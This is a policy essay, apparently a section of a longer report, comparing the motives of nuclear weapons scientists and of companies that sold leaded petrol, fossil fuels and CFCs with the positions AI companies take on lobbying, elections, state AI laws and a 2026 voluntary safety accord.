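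Critics of AI companies see a commercial motive in the companies' warnings. Some have called predictions of mass job losses a marketing stunt, Hindustan Times reports. Warning that a product could transform the world does advertise its power. But a commercial motive explains executives' warnings better than those of Coxon, who no longer had a product to sell. A company also invites regulation when it tells the public that its work might kill everyone.

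People who build AI have much more money at stake than people who warn about its dangers, since few charities can offer anything like the shares of a leading company. But if self-image and friendship bias people as much as money does, we can infer little from this difference about who is more biased. We also can't determine how dangerous AI is from either group's motives. Statements deserve more weight when they go against the speaker's interests, as when a shareholder reports a danger that could delay a launch, or a safety group reports that an ability it had warned about has not appeared.

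## Why did scientists go on building nuclear weapons?

AI researchers have so much money at stake that it is hard to tell what else motivates them. The scientists who designed the first nuclear weapons drew ordinary salaries and owned no shares in what they built. Even the chemical company DuPont, which built the reactors that made plutonium for the early bombs, agreed to a profit of one dollar. If these scientists carried on after their original reason had gone, money can hardly explain it. Habit, curiosity or loyalty might explain it, but so might good new reasons.

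### After the German threat

The United States set up the Manhattan Project in 1942 to build an atomic bomb. Many of its scientists joined because they feared Germany would build one first. *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) called this fear the main motive of the American scientists who had started the work.

In November 1944 the Alsos mission, an American team that followed the armies across Europe to investigate German physics, captured papers in Strasbourg that made it fairly clear Germany was far from building a bomb. The news reached General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, and a small circle around him, but it spread unevenly. At least one physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, knew by the end of the year. Franck and colleagues, who worked at the project's Chicago laboratory, wrote that they had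 lived "in constant apprehension" of German progress until the last day of the war in Europe. Some scientists may therefore have kept working that winter because nobody had told them how far behind Germany was.

That explanation does not cover the period after Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, when work at Los Alamos sped up. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, later testified that his staff never worked harder than between the surrender and the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August. The army planned to invade Japan on 1 November and expected enormous casualties. Officials also wanted a successful test before President Truman met Stalin in mid-July.

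Germany had never mattered as much to the officials as it did to the scientists. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*, cites minutes from May 1943 showing that the committee overseeing the project already thought a Japanese fleet was the best first target, partly because it expected the Japanese to learn less than the Germans from a bomb that failed to explode. Several historians have found no sign that planners ever systematically considered using the bomb in Europe. So although Germany's defeat removed a rival, the officials still had their intended target.

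Groves also had a more personal reason to continue. In March 1945 the Under Secretary of War asked him whether anyone was flinching from using the bomb. Groves recorded replying that flinching would cause a complete mess and damage the reputation of anyone who had "authorized or urged or even permitted the work". The two men agreed that defeating Germany would end the race but not the need to go ahead. Groves's record is unusually direct evidence that past commitment weighed on a decision-maker, because he wrote it at the time. It does not prove that the commitment was decisive, since he also believed in using the bomb against Japan.

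### Why Rotblat left and his colleagues stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, left the project on Christmas Eve 1944. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed in building a bomb.

Rotblat had not found it easy to join. Miller (2005), in *leaving manhatten project*, quotes him as saying that he "gradually" worked out a rationale for the research, and convinced himself that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using one. He never imagined that the Allies would drop theirs, even on Germany. That may have been wishful thinking, but it gave him an unusually clear test of whether to stay, since there was nothing to deter if Germany had no bomb.

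Rotblat kept working on the bomb despite his doubts. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls Groves remarking over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. The physicist Niels Bohr also talked to Rotblat about the danger of a nuclear arms race after the war. According to the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he stayed, unhappily, because he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut. He asked to leave once he learned that they had given up on building a bomb.

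In Rotblat's account, the colleagues who stayed gave several reasons. The most common was strong curiosity about whether their calculations were right. These scientists thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others wanted to wait until the war was over, because they believed the bomb would save American lives by ending it quickly. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped but feared that saying so would harm their careers. Rotblat thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide what to do with their work.

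He published this 40 years later, from conversations he remembered, and did not estimate the size of any of the groups. But other scientists gave similar accounts. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, testified in 1954 that he had paid little attention to moral questions during the war because "we had a job to do and a very hard one" (hearing transcript in Polenberg, 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). Shortly before his death, Richard Feynman, another physicist at Los Alamos, ruefully told the BBC that in the rush he had forgotten to think about why he joined.

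Bethe and Feynman described something closer to inertia than to motivated reasoning. They had stopped asking whether the bomb was still necessary, and neither said he had persuaded himself that it was.

The way Los Alamos was run made it easier for scientists not to ask whether they should continue. It was isolated, and staff could rarely leave even for a day. According to an interview published by Voices of the Manhattan Project, Oppenheimer held weekly meetings where scientists could discuss everything going on in the laboratory, and ran it so as to keep everybody there. When Rotblat asked to leave, security officers produced a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He easily disproved the main claims, but the intelligence chief still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. He agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in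 Poland, so his colleagues never had to consider whether his real reason applied to them.

### The protests in Chicago

Most of the organised dissent came from the Chicago laboratory. By 1945 it had largely solved its main problems, and Byers thinks the slower pace gave its staff time to discuss what would happen after the war. The comparison with Los Alamos supports the idea that a deadline can leave people little time for doubts. But Chicago also had two determined organisers, the physicists James Franck and Leo Szilard, who may account for some of the difference.

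On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised the Secretary of War on atomic policy, concluded that the United States should bomb Japan as soon as possible without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Franck's group finished its reply ten days later. It wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb to representatives of other countries on a desert or barren island. It argued that a surprise attack on Japan would shock the world, start an arms race and make other governments less willing to trust an American proposal for international control. The group expected rivals to catch up with the United States in only three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

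Franck and colleagues also considered the sunk-cost argument that the public would expect a return on so much taxpayers' money. They answered that Americans had accepted large stocks of poison gas that nobody used, and that the plants could later produce power.

Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, forwarded the report with a covering note, which Byers reads as an attempt to weaken the report's effect. The government then asked four leading scientists, including Compton and Oppenheimer, whether a demonstration could end the war. They replied that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". According to *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb’s power, ahead of Hiroshima* (2016), the public could not read the report until the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published it in May 1946.

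In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July, Szilard and 69 others at Chicago asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had heard detailed surrender terms and refused them. An earlier draft had opposed using it at all. According to *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016), the army stopped the petition from circulating at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to collect signatures, saying that scientists had no business applying political pressure of that kind. Groves held the petition until August, when an official filed it as secret, and neither Truman nor the Secretary of War saw it.

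Officials may have retaliated against the scientists who signed. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, found two later government lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often gave the date they stopped working for the project. He infers that officials used the lists for this purpose. Few signers worked on weapons after the war, though some did not want to.

Compton also had the Chicago scientists polled. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reports 150 secret ballots from about two-thirds of the academic staff eligible to vote.

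| What the United States should do | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb however would best bring a quick surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Demonstrate the bomb in America to Japanese representatives, then give a chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but not use it as a weapon | 16 | 11% |
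| Keep the bomb secret and not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Eighty-five per cent wanted something less than immediate full use, but only 13 per cent would have ruled out military use altogether. The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", could mean destroying an empty island or a naval base full of people. Compton told the army that he preferred this option too. He had just advised direct military use, so he evidently did not take it to mean a harmless display.

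The report, the petition and the poll were all about whether to use the bomb, and none proposed to stop making it. Franck's group even argued that if international control looked unlikely, the United States should keep the bomb hidden and go on developing it to increase its lead. Rotblat's view that the work should have ended with the German threat had little organised support, even among the dissenters.

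### Was there a good reason to continue in 1945?

A scientist who wanted to end the war with Japan had a serious reason to finish the bomb. Historians disagree about whether Truman needed the bomb to end the war. The US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably by 1 November, without the bomb, an invasion or a Soviet attack. The historian Richard Frank has argued that Japan's leaders were not ready to accept terms the Allies could have offered. Scientists at Los Alamos could not have settled this question, and most of them knew less about Japan's position than officials did.

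Historians also disagree about why the government used the bomb. The physicist Patrick Blackett argued soon after the war that the bombing was largely a move in power politics against the Soviet Union, and Byers tends to agree. Groves's remark to Rotblat fits this view, as does Szilard's recollection that James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, thought the bomb would make the Soviets "more manageable". The historian Barton Bernstein gives more weight to inertia. In his view, Truman inherited the assumption that the United States would use the bomb and found no reason to question it.

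Different forces may have kept officials and scientists going. The war with Japan gave officials a strategic reason to continue that did not depend on Germany. It also gave the scientists an adequate reason to stay, but the accounts by Bethe and Feynman suggest that many of them never weighed it up. They might still have decided to stay if they had.

### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

The atomic bombs of 1945 released energy by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, which physicists called the Super, would use such a bomb to fuse light atoms, and its power would have no clear upper limit. Teller had wanted to build one since the war.

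After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear work, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Eight of the nine members of the advisory committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, met on 29 October and unanimously advised against it, though they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They recommended making more and better atomic bombs instead.

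Oppenheimer and five others wrote in an annex that holding back was a chance to set limits on war by example. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi went further in theirs, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". Oppenheimer told the 1954 hearing that the committee had opposed only a crash programme. Time's *National Affairs* reported that he conceded under cross-examination that the annex he signed had opposed the programme itself and had said the United States should never produce a Super.

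The committee's reasons were partly strategic. Oppenheimer explained that American cities were more vulnerable than Soviet ones, and that the Soviets tended to copy American weapons, so an American programme would make a Soviet one more likely. He also testified that the armed forces had shown little interest in bigger bombs before the Soviet test. A week before the meeting, he had written to James Conant, another committee member, that politicians and soldiers had seized on the Super as the answer to the Soviet advance. The technical case had hardly changed in seven years, so he attributed the new enthusiasm to "two experienced promoters", Teller and the physicist Ernest Lawrence.

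On 31 January 1950, Truman ordered the programme to go ahead. According to participants, he asked whether the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb, heard that they could, and decided within minutes. That month Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked in Bethe's division, confessed to passing atomic secrets to the Soviets.

Some historians think Truman missed an opportunity. McGeorge Bundy, who advised President Kennedy on national security and later wrote a history of nuclear decisions, thought the United States should first have proposed that neither country test a hydrogen bomb. Bethe had suggested something similar at the time, with talks limited to six months or a year. Andrei Sakharov, who had been helping to design the Soviet bomb since 1948, gave strong evidence on the other side. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness.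 The Soviets tested a device that used some fusion in August 1953, nine months after the first full American test. If Sakharov was right, the fear of a Soviet hydrogen bomb was justified, unlike the earlier fear of a German atomic bomb.

### How much does "technically sweet" explain?

For a year after Truman's decision, the programme went badly. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and others at Los Alamos calculated that the existing design would probably fail or use up too many atomic bombs. In early 1951, Ulam and Teller found a different approach, which used radiation from an atomic bomb to compress separate fusion fuel. Oppenheimer chaired a meeting about it at Princeton that June. Gordon Dean, head of the Atomic Energy Commission, remembered him as "almost thrilled". Within four days, Dean committed the agency to a new plant, with no money in the budget for it.

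In 1954, a board held a hearing to decide whether Oppenheimer could keep his access to secrets. His opposition to the hydrogen bomb was one of the matters against him. He told the board that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". He thought people argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded, as had happened with the atomic bomb. He could not imagine that the committee's report would have had the same tone if its members had known in 1949 what they knew in 1951, though he was not sure the others would agree.

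The remark is often quoted as a confession that curiosity overcame conscience, and this is partly right. A better design did not answer the moral objection, since it made a weapon of unlimited power more likely to exist. But Oppenheimer had apparently found the objection easier to hold while the design was poor. Three days after the remark, the board's chairman, Gordon Gray, asked him whether his concern had grown as the weapon became more practical. Oppenheimer replied that the opposite was nearer the truth. He said the 1949 plan had been "a tortured thing", so people could also argue that they did not want the weapon even if they could have it. Once he saw how to make it, he felt that "one had to at least make the thing".

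But the new design also changed the strategic position. The case for restraint in 1949 depended partly on the hope that neither side would find a workable hydrogen bomb. Bethe began working on thermonuclear weapons in the summer of 1950 mainly because he hoped to prove they were impossible. After the discovery, he thought that if they were possible, the United States should have them first. An adviser who didn't care about elegant physics could have reasoned the same way.

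The timing also weakens the explanation from curiosity. Oppenheimer's committee stopped questioning the policy as soon as Truman announced it, more than a year before the new design, and began advising on how to carry it out. Deference to an elected president explains that change better than technical beauty does. The design seems to have made Oppenheimer enthusiastic about a programme he was already advising on out of duty. His testimony is also imperfect evidence of his motives, because he was defending himself against the charge of obstructing the programme. It helped his case to say that he had opposed the programme because the physics was bad and had stopped opposing it when the physics improved.

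Bethe's case shows that people can carry on with work without persuading themselves that it is right. He refused to join Teller in October 1949 after a long conversation with a friend about what a war with hydrogen bombs would do. He agreed to work on them when the Korean War broke out in June 1950, but his doubts remained. "I still feel that maybe I have done the wrong thing," he told the board, "but I have done it."

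Dissent again harmed the person who voiced it. According to the Atomic Energy Commission's decision, a majority of the board recommended against restoring Oppenheimer's access to secret information, and the commission agreed. The hearing took place after the hydrogen bomb was built, so it cannot explain why scientists worked on it in 1950, but it may well have affected what government scientists were willing to say afterwards.

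### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles that could cross an ocean. The belief had some basis, because the Soviets had launched the first satellite in October 1957 and their leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of mass-producing missiles. In 1958 American intelligence agencies thought the Soviets could have 500 of these missiles by the early 1960s. In September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, the agencies cut their estimate of the current force to between 10 and 25 launchers. Later accounts put the real number as low as four.

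The uncertainty left room for motivated reasoning. The US Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, tended to give the highest estimates of the Soviet force, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, tended to give lower ones. All three saw much the same intelligence. The Air Force's analysts may have believed their figures or chosen them to win a larger budget. High estimates benefited missile makers, so profit was a stronger motive here than in the Manhattan Project. They also helped Kennedy, who campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that his opponents had let the country fall behind.

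President Kennedy's Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that the Soviets were not ahead in missiles. The government still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Historians disagree about how much this was due to campaign promises, pressure from the Air Force and Congress, or a genuine judgement that a large force able to survive a surprise attack would make war less likely. The last reason would have been reasonable even with an accurate count of Soviet missiles, but the mistaken fear of a Soviet lead had made it much easier to win support for the larger programme.

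### Differences from AI

The American government was the only customer for American nuclear weapons, so Truman could decide whether to build the hydrogen bomb and could later have stopped the work. An AI company has many customers, so a government that wanted it to stop would have to pass a law or apply some other pressure. A weapons scientist who deferred to the president was deferring to an elected official, whereas an AI researcher who leaves the decision to a chief executive is deferring to someone who may own billions of dollars in shares.

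Secrecy kept Rotblat's colleagues from learning his reasons for leaving, and kept Szilard's petition from reaching the president. AI companies keep secrets too, but their employees can argue about the danger in public, as some did by signing the July 2026 letter for slower development. Most AI researchers who stay have therefore heard the case against their work, so it is harder for them to say, as Feynman did, that they forgot to think about it.

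AI systems already do useful work for a great many people, and better ones might help to cure diseases. Nuclear weapons had no everyday use, so a delay in building them would not have deprived patients or businesses of any product. The benefits of AI give researchers a reason to continue that the designers of the hydrogen bomb did not have, and their employers have far more to gain than DuPont's one-dollar fee.

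## How have businesses resisted limits on dangerous products?

Companies that sell a profitable product usually resist attempts to limit it, at least at first. Historians can trace how companies resisted limits on leaded petrol, fossil fuels and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, because archives and lawsuits have made many private letters and reports public.

### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking, which made more powerful cars possible. Doctors already knew that lead was a poison. The Surgeon General, who headed the US Public Health Service, asked DuPont, one of the additive's manufacturers, whether anyone had considered the effects on public health. Midgley replied that nobody had collected experimental data, but that the average street would probably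 contain too little lead to detect. Sales began in February 1923.

General Motors paid the US Bureau of Mines to study the exhaust. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) traces how the industry tightened its control over the results. The first agreement left the bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. By June 1924, General Motors had the right to comment on the bureau's papers before publication. Two months later the Ethyl Corporation, a new company that sold the additive, got the right to approve them.

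In October 1924, five of the 49 workers who handled tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey died, and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations and other signs of severe poisoning. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded petrol. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines announced that the danger to the public seemed remote.

The Surgeon General called a conference in May 1925, and Ethyl suspended sales that month. Frank Howard, who spoke for the company, called its lead additive an "apparent gift of God" and said that better fuel was essential to civilisation. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, wanted manufacturers to prove the additive harmless before selling it. He predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government noticed. Robert Kehoe, a doctor who advised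 Ethyl, promised that the company would stop selling the additive "from that moment" if anyone showed it was actually dangerous.

Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe’s Paradigm of ‘‘Show Me the Data’’*, argues that Ethyl risked very little by making this promise, because it would lose nothing if lead in exhaust was harmless and could keep selling for the years it would take to prove any harm. However, many health officials with no stake in Ethyl also thought it unfair to ban the product without clearer evidence. The Surgeon General told the conference that no federal law would let his service control interstate sales even if the additive proved harmful.

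A committee of scientists then examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, and concluded after seven months that there were no good grounds for a ban. It warned that longer exposure might cause less obvious chronic diseases, and asked the government to continue the research with money from Congress. The government did not, so Kehoe continued it in a laboratory that the lead industry built for him. The industry also paid almost all of his salary. He later called this laboratory the only source of new information on safe levels of lead.

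The first effective challenge came in the 1960s from Clair Patterson, a geochemist who measured how far modern lead levels exceeded natural ones. By the early 1970s American cars were releasing more than 270,000 tons of lead a year. The government then began to restrict lead in petrol, helped by a change in the car industry's interests. General Motors had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, and it now needed unleaded petrol because lead ruined the catalytic converters it planned to fit to meet new pollution limits. The United States ended sales of leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria became the last country to do so in 2021.

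### Exxon's forecasts

Ethyl's managers may have believed their product was safe, since much of the research they saw came from people they paid. Exxon's managers had less excuse, because the company's own scientists had warned them that burning fossil fuels would heat the planet.

*Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared forecasts that ExxonMobil's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. It gave each forecast a skill score, which is 100 per cent for a perfect forecast and zero for one no better than assuming no warming. If the world warmed by 0.20°C a decade, a forecast of 0.15°C would miss a quarter of the warming and score 75 per cent. The average score was about 72 per cent. Between 63 and 83 per cent of the forecasts were consistent with later observations, depending on the method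 of comparison.

In public, the company cast doubt on the same science. Its chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an oil industry conference in Beijing in 1997 that the earth was cooler than 20 years earlier. Errors in early satellite records, which researchers later corrected, gave this claim some support, but ground thermometers showed clear warming. In an earlier analysis of the company's documents up to 2014, Supran and Oreskes (2017) found that about four-fifths of the internal papers and journal articles that took a position accepted that people were warming the planet, while about four-fifths of the newspaper advertisements expressed doubt.

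ExxonMobil says that its critics misrepresent an honest internal debate, and points out that its scientists published much of their work. Some of the forecasts also came from outside researchers, whose results Exxon's staff passed on. Having published the work is a good defence against the charge that Exxon hid the science, but not against the charge that its advertisements contradicted the science.

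Motivated reasoning does not seem to have affected the forecasts of Exxon's scientists much. The company could still mislead the public because other people wrote its speeches and advertisements. Similarly, an AI company's researchers might judge a risk well and give that judgment in a survey, while its lobbyists tell lawmakers something different.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, called the theory unproven. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health by damaging the ozone layer. Kehoe had made much the same promise for Ethyl 50 years earlier.

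The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but DuPont and other manufacturers resisted further limits. DuPont largely stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, when new rules seemed unlikely. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year DuPont publicly supported international limits, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve production by the end of the century.

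On 4 March 1988, DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts in CFCs. Eleven days later, a panel of scientists organised by NASA reported that ozone had declined over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. DuPont announced on 24 March that it would stop making CFCs.

In *There's Money in the Air* (1997), Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont supported regulation because it expected to gain from it. Substitutes would sell for several times the price of CFCs, but few customers would buy them while CFCs were still available. DuPont could also afford more research than its smaller competitors. Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) supports this explanation less, because most of the progress on substitutes came after governments had agreed on limits. When DuPont changed its position in 1986, it could not be sure that it would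 win the new market.

The new science probably explains why DuPont acted in March 1988, since little else changed in those three weeks. DuPont could act so quickly because CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, the treaty had already committed its competitors to cuts, and DuPont had a reasonable chance of selling the replacements. An AI company that stopped developing stronger models would have no substitute to sell and would give up a much larger share of its business.

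### Arguments that honest companies also use

These companies shared several methods. They demanded proof of harm before accepting limits, paid for research, offered to police themselves and warned about competition from abroad. Emery Hayhurst, a respected health official who secretly consulted for Ethyl, privately agreed that lead did not belong in the human body. But he thought strict rules would stop America from surviving "among the nations". American CFC makers complained that Europe had not banned spray cans. Before the Kyoto climate talks of 1997, fossil fuel companies objected that a treaty would exempt China and India.

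A company with a safe product might make the same arguments. In 1977 American regulators proposed banning the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Manufacturers objected that the evidence did not apply to people, and Congress blocked the ban. Later research showed that the cancers came from a process specific to rats, and in 2000 the government removed saccharin from its list of suspected carcinogens. People remember leaded petrol better than saccharin because its critics were right, so a list of famous cases exaggerates how often industry is wrong.

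When a company demands proof of harm, it matters who can collect that proof. Ethyl asked for evidence and then controlled most of the research that could have produced it. DuPont did not control research on the atmosphere, and when public scientists found a decline in ozone, it kept its promise, though 13 years late. For AI companies, the closest equivalent question is whether outside evaluators can examine unreleased models and publish what they find.

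The harm from waiting for proof also depends on the product. The ozone layer recovers over decades once people stop releasing CFCs. If AI systems escaped human control, people might be unable to regain it, so a rule adopted only after a large accident could come too late.

### What AI companies spend on lobbying

Anthropic first registered to lobby the federal government in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 that summer, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Between July and September 2026, Anthropic spent $2.11 million, OpenAI $1.53 million and the chip maker Nvidia $2.15 million, according to company filings reported in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Nvidia used a different accounting rule, so its figure is not exactly comparable.

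These sums are small for companies of this size. Anthropic spent about $1 on federal lobbying for every $8,000 of revenue that quarter. The totals also cover much besides AI safety, including chip exports, children's safety online and electricity for data centres. In PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that companies lobby for government support as much as against regulation. Companies can also lobby for stricter rules, so spending alone does not measure resistance to regulation.

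### The 2026 elections

AI companies, their leaders and their investors spent far more on the congressional elections of November 2026, funding both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund that favours light federal regulation, raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Public First, which favours stricter rules, raised $80 million through its main fund, half of it from Anthropic. The table gives spending and results from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

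| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | more than $63m | at least $54m |
| Candidates for Congress elected | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48 |
| Spending on Alex Bores, who lost | $15m for him | $8m against him |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it supported many candidates in safe seats. Bores's race was a better test. He had written New York's AI safety law, and Leading the Future chose him as its first target. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) quotes the group's claim that such state laws would "open the door for China to win". Bores lost a Democratic primary in June, although Public First spent nearly twice as much in support of him. The attacks may have worked, or voters may have had other reasons to prefer his opponent.

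The victory cost Leading the Future a second donation of $25 million, which Brockman cancelled because OpenAI's employees objected so strongly. Meta, which had its own political funds, took back $25 million of the $65 million it had put in, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had written AI laws in California and Colorado, won seats with Public First's help.

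Democrats won both houses of Congress, and many of them had campaigned against technology companies. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that both AI funds had largely stopped supporting candidates directly in general elections, so neither can claim much credit for the national result. But money may still help block a law. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election, and the Democrats will have 56.

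Brockman's donations also show why it is hard to speak of a company's position. OpenAI's chief executive had signed a warning about extinction and endorsed slowing down, while Brockman, its president, was personally funding a campaign against state safety laws. Brockman may have thought a single federal law would work better, or that the warning was exaggerated. OpenAI's employees, at least, did not accept that his donations were unrelated to the company.

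### From SB 1047 to weaker state laws

California came close to a strict AI law in 2024. Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down and take reasonable care to prevent disasters. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's investment firm opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate such risks and that the bill might drive engineers out of California. Many academics objected too, mainly because they feared it would discourage companies from publishing models for anyone to use.

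Wiener made changes that Anthropic asked for, including the removal of a provision that would have let the state's attorney general sue developers for poor safety practices before a disaster happened. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk also supported the bill. The legislature passed it, but Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it regulated models based on their size rather than how people used them, and that it lacked a proper empirical basis.

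A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener that Anthropic endorsed. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not let the state block a dangerous model. The industry's opposition to SB 1047 probably contributed to the milder law, although Newsom's objections did not come only from companies.

### Attempts to override state law

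Companies that dislike state laws can ask Congress to replace them with a national one, which lawyers call preemption. Preemption does not have to weaken safety. Matt Schruers, head of an association of technology companies, told a panel in December 2026 that conflicting definitions and requirements would be hardest on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, answered that a bill in Congress would stop states from responding to new dangers for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI".

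The complaint about conflicting state laws is reasonable, but the first major proposal did not include a national law to replace them. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Anthropic's lobbying against the ban angered White House officials, Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

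President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that set up a group of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado, which faced lawsuits from the Justice Department and Musk's xAI, replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled. A legal threat can therefore have an effect even if judges might have rejected it.

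The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would originally have barred states from adding their own rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November 2026 its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, outlined a new version that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan's Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.

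### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring worked. It also promised to hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for fixing any problems.

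Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no standard testing method. A company could choose a lenient auditor and still keep its promise.

After the 1926 report, Ethyl also voluntarily adopted the committee's safety measures for workers, which Nriagu interprets as an attempt to prevent legislation. These measures protected the people who handled concentrated lead but did nothing about lead in the streets. The AI accord at least covers the main danger to the public, and it took effect immediately, whereas a law could have taken years.

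Signing the accord is not evidence that a company opposes binding rules. Trump had rejected calls for regulation and wanted the industry to police itself, so a voluntary agreement was probably all the companies could get from him. OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules earlier the same month, and Amodei has since proposed legislation. The accord would delay regulation only if lawmakers treated it as a substitute.

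### Do companies ask for regulation to shut out rivals?

Companies sometimes want rules because the rules would hurt their competitors more. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing this kind of regulatory capture by frightening people (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026).

Safety rules can give large developers an advantage over small ones. Suppose a new law required every developer to spend $20 million a year on tests and audits. Anthropic, whose third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year, would spend 0.03 per cent of its revenue on compliance. A startup with revenue of $100 million would spend 20 per cent, and investors might decide not to fund it. Anthropic would gain an advantage over smaller competitors even if everyone who supported the law did so out of concern for safety.

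However, the rules that Anthropic published in June 2026 would exempt such a startup. They would cover only developers that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). In this example, a company just above the revenue threshold would spend 4 per cent of its revenue on audits. Anthropic's main American competitors are well above the threshold and could easily afford the same audits. Sacks replied in October that a lower threshold for what counted as a frontier model could still affect much of Silicon Valley.

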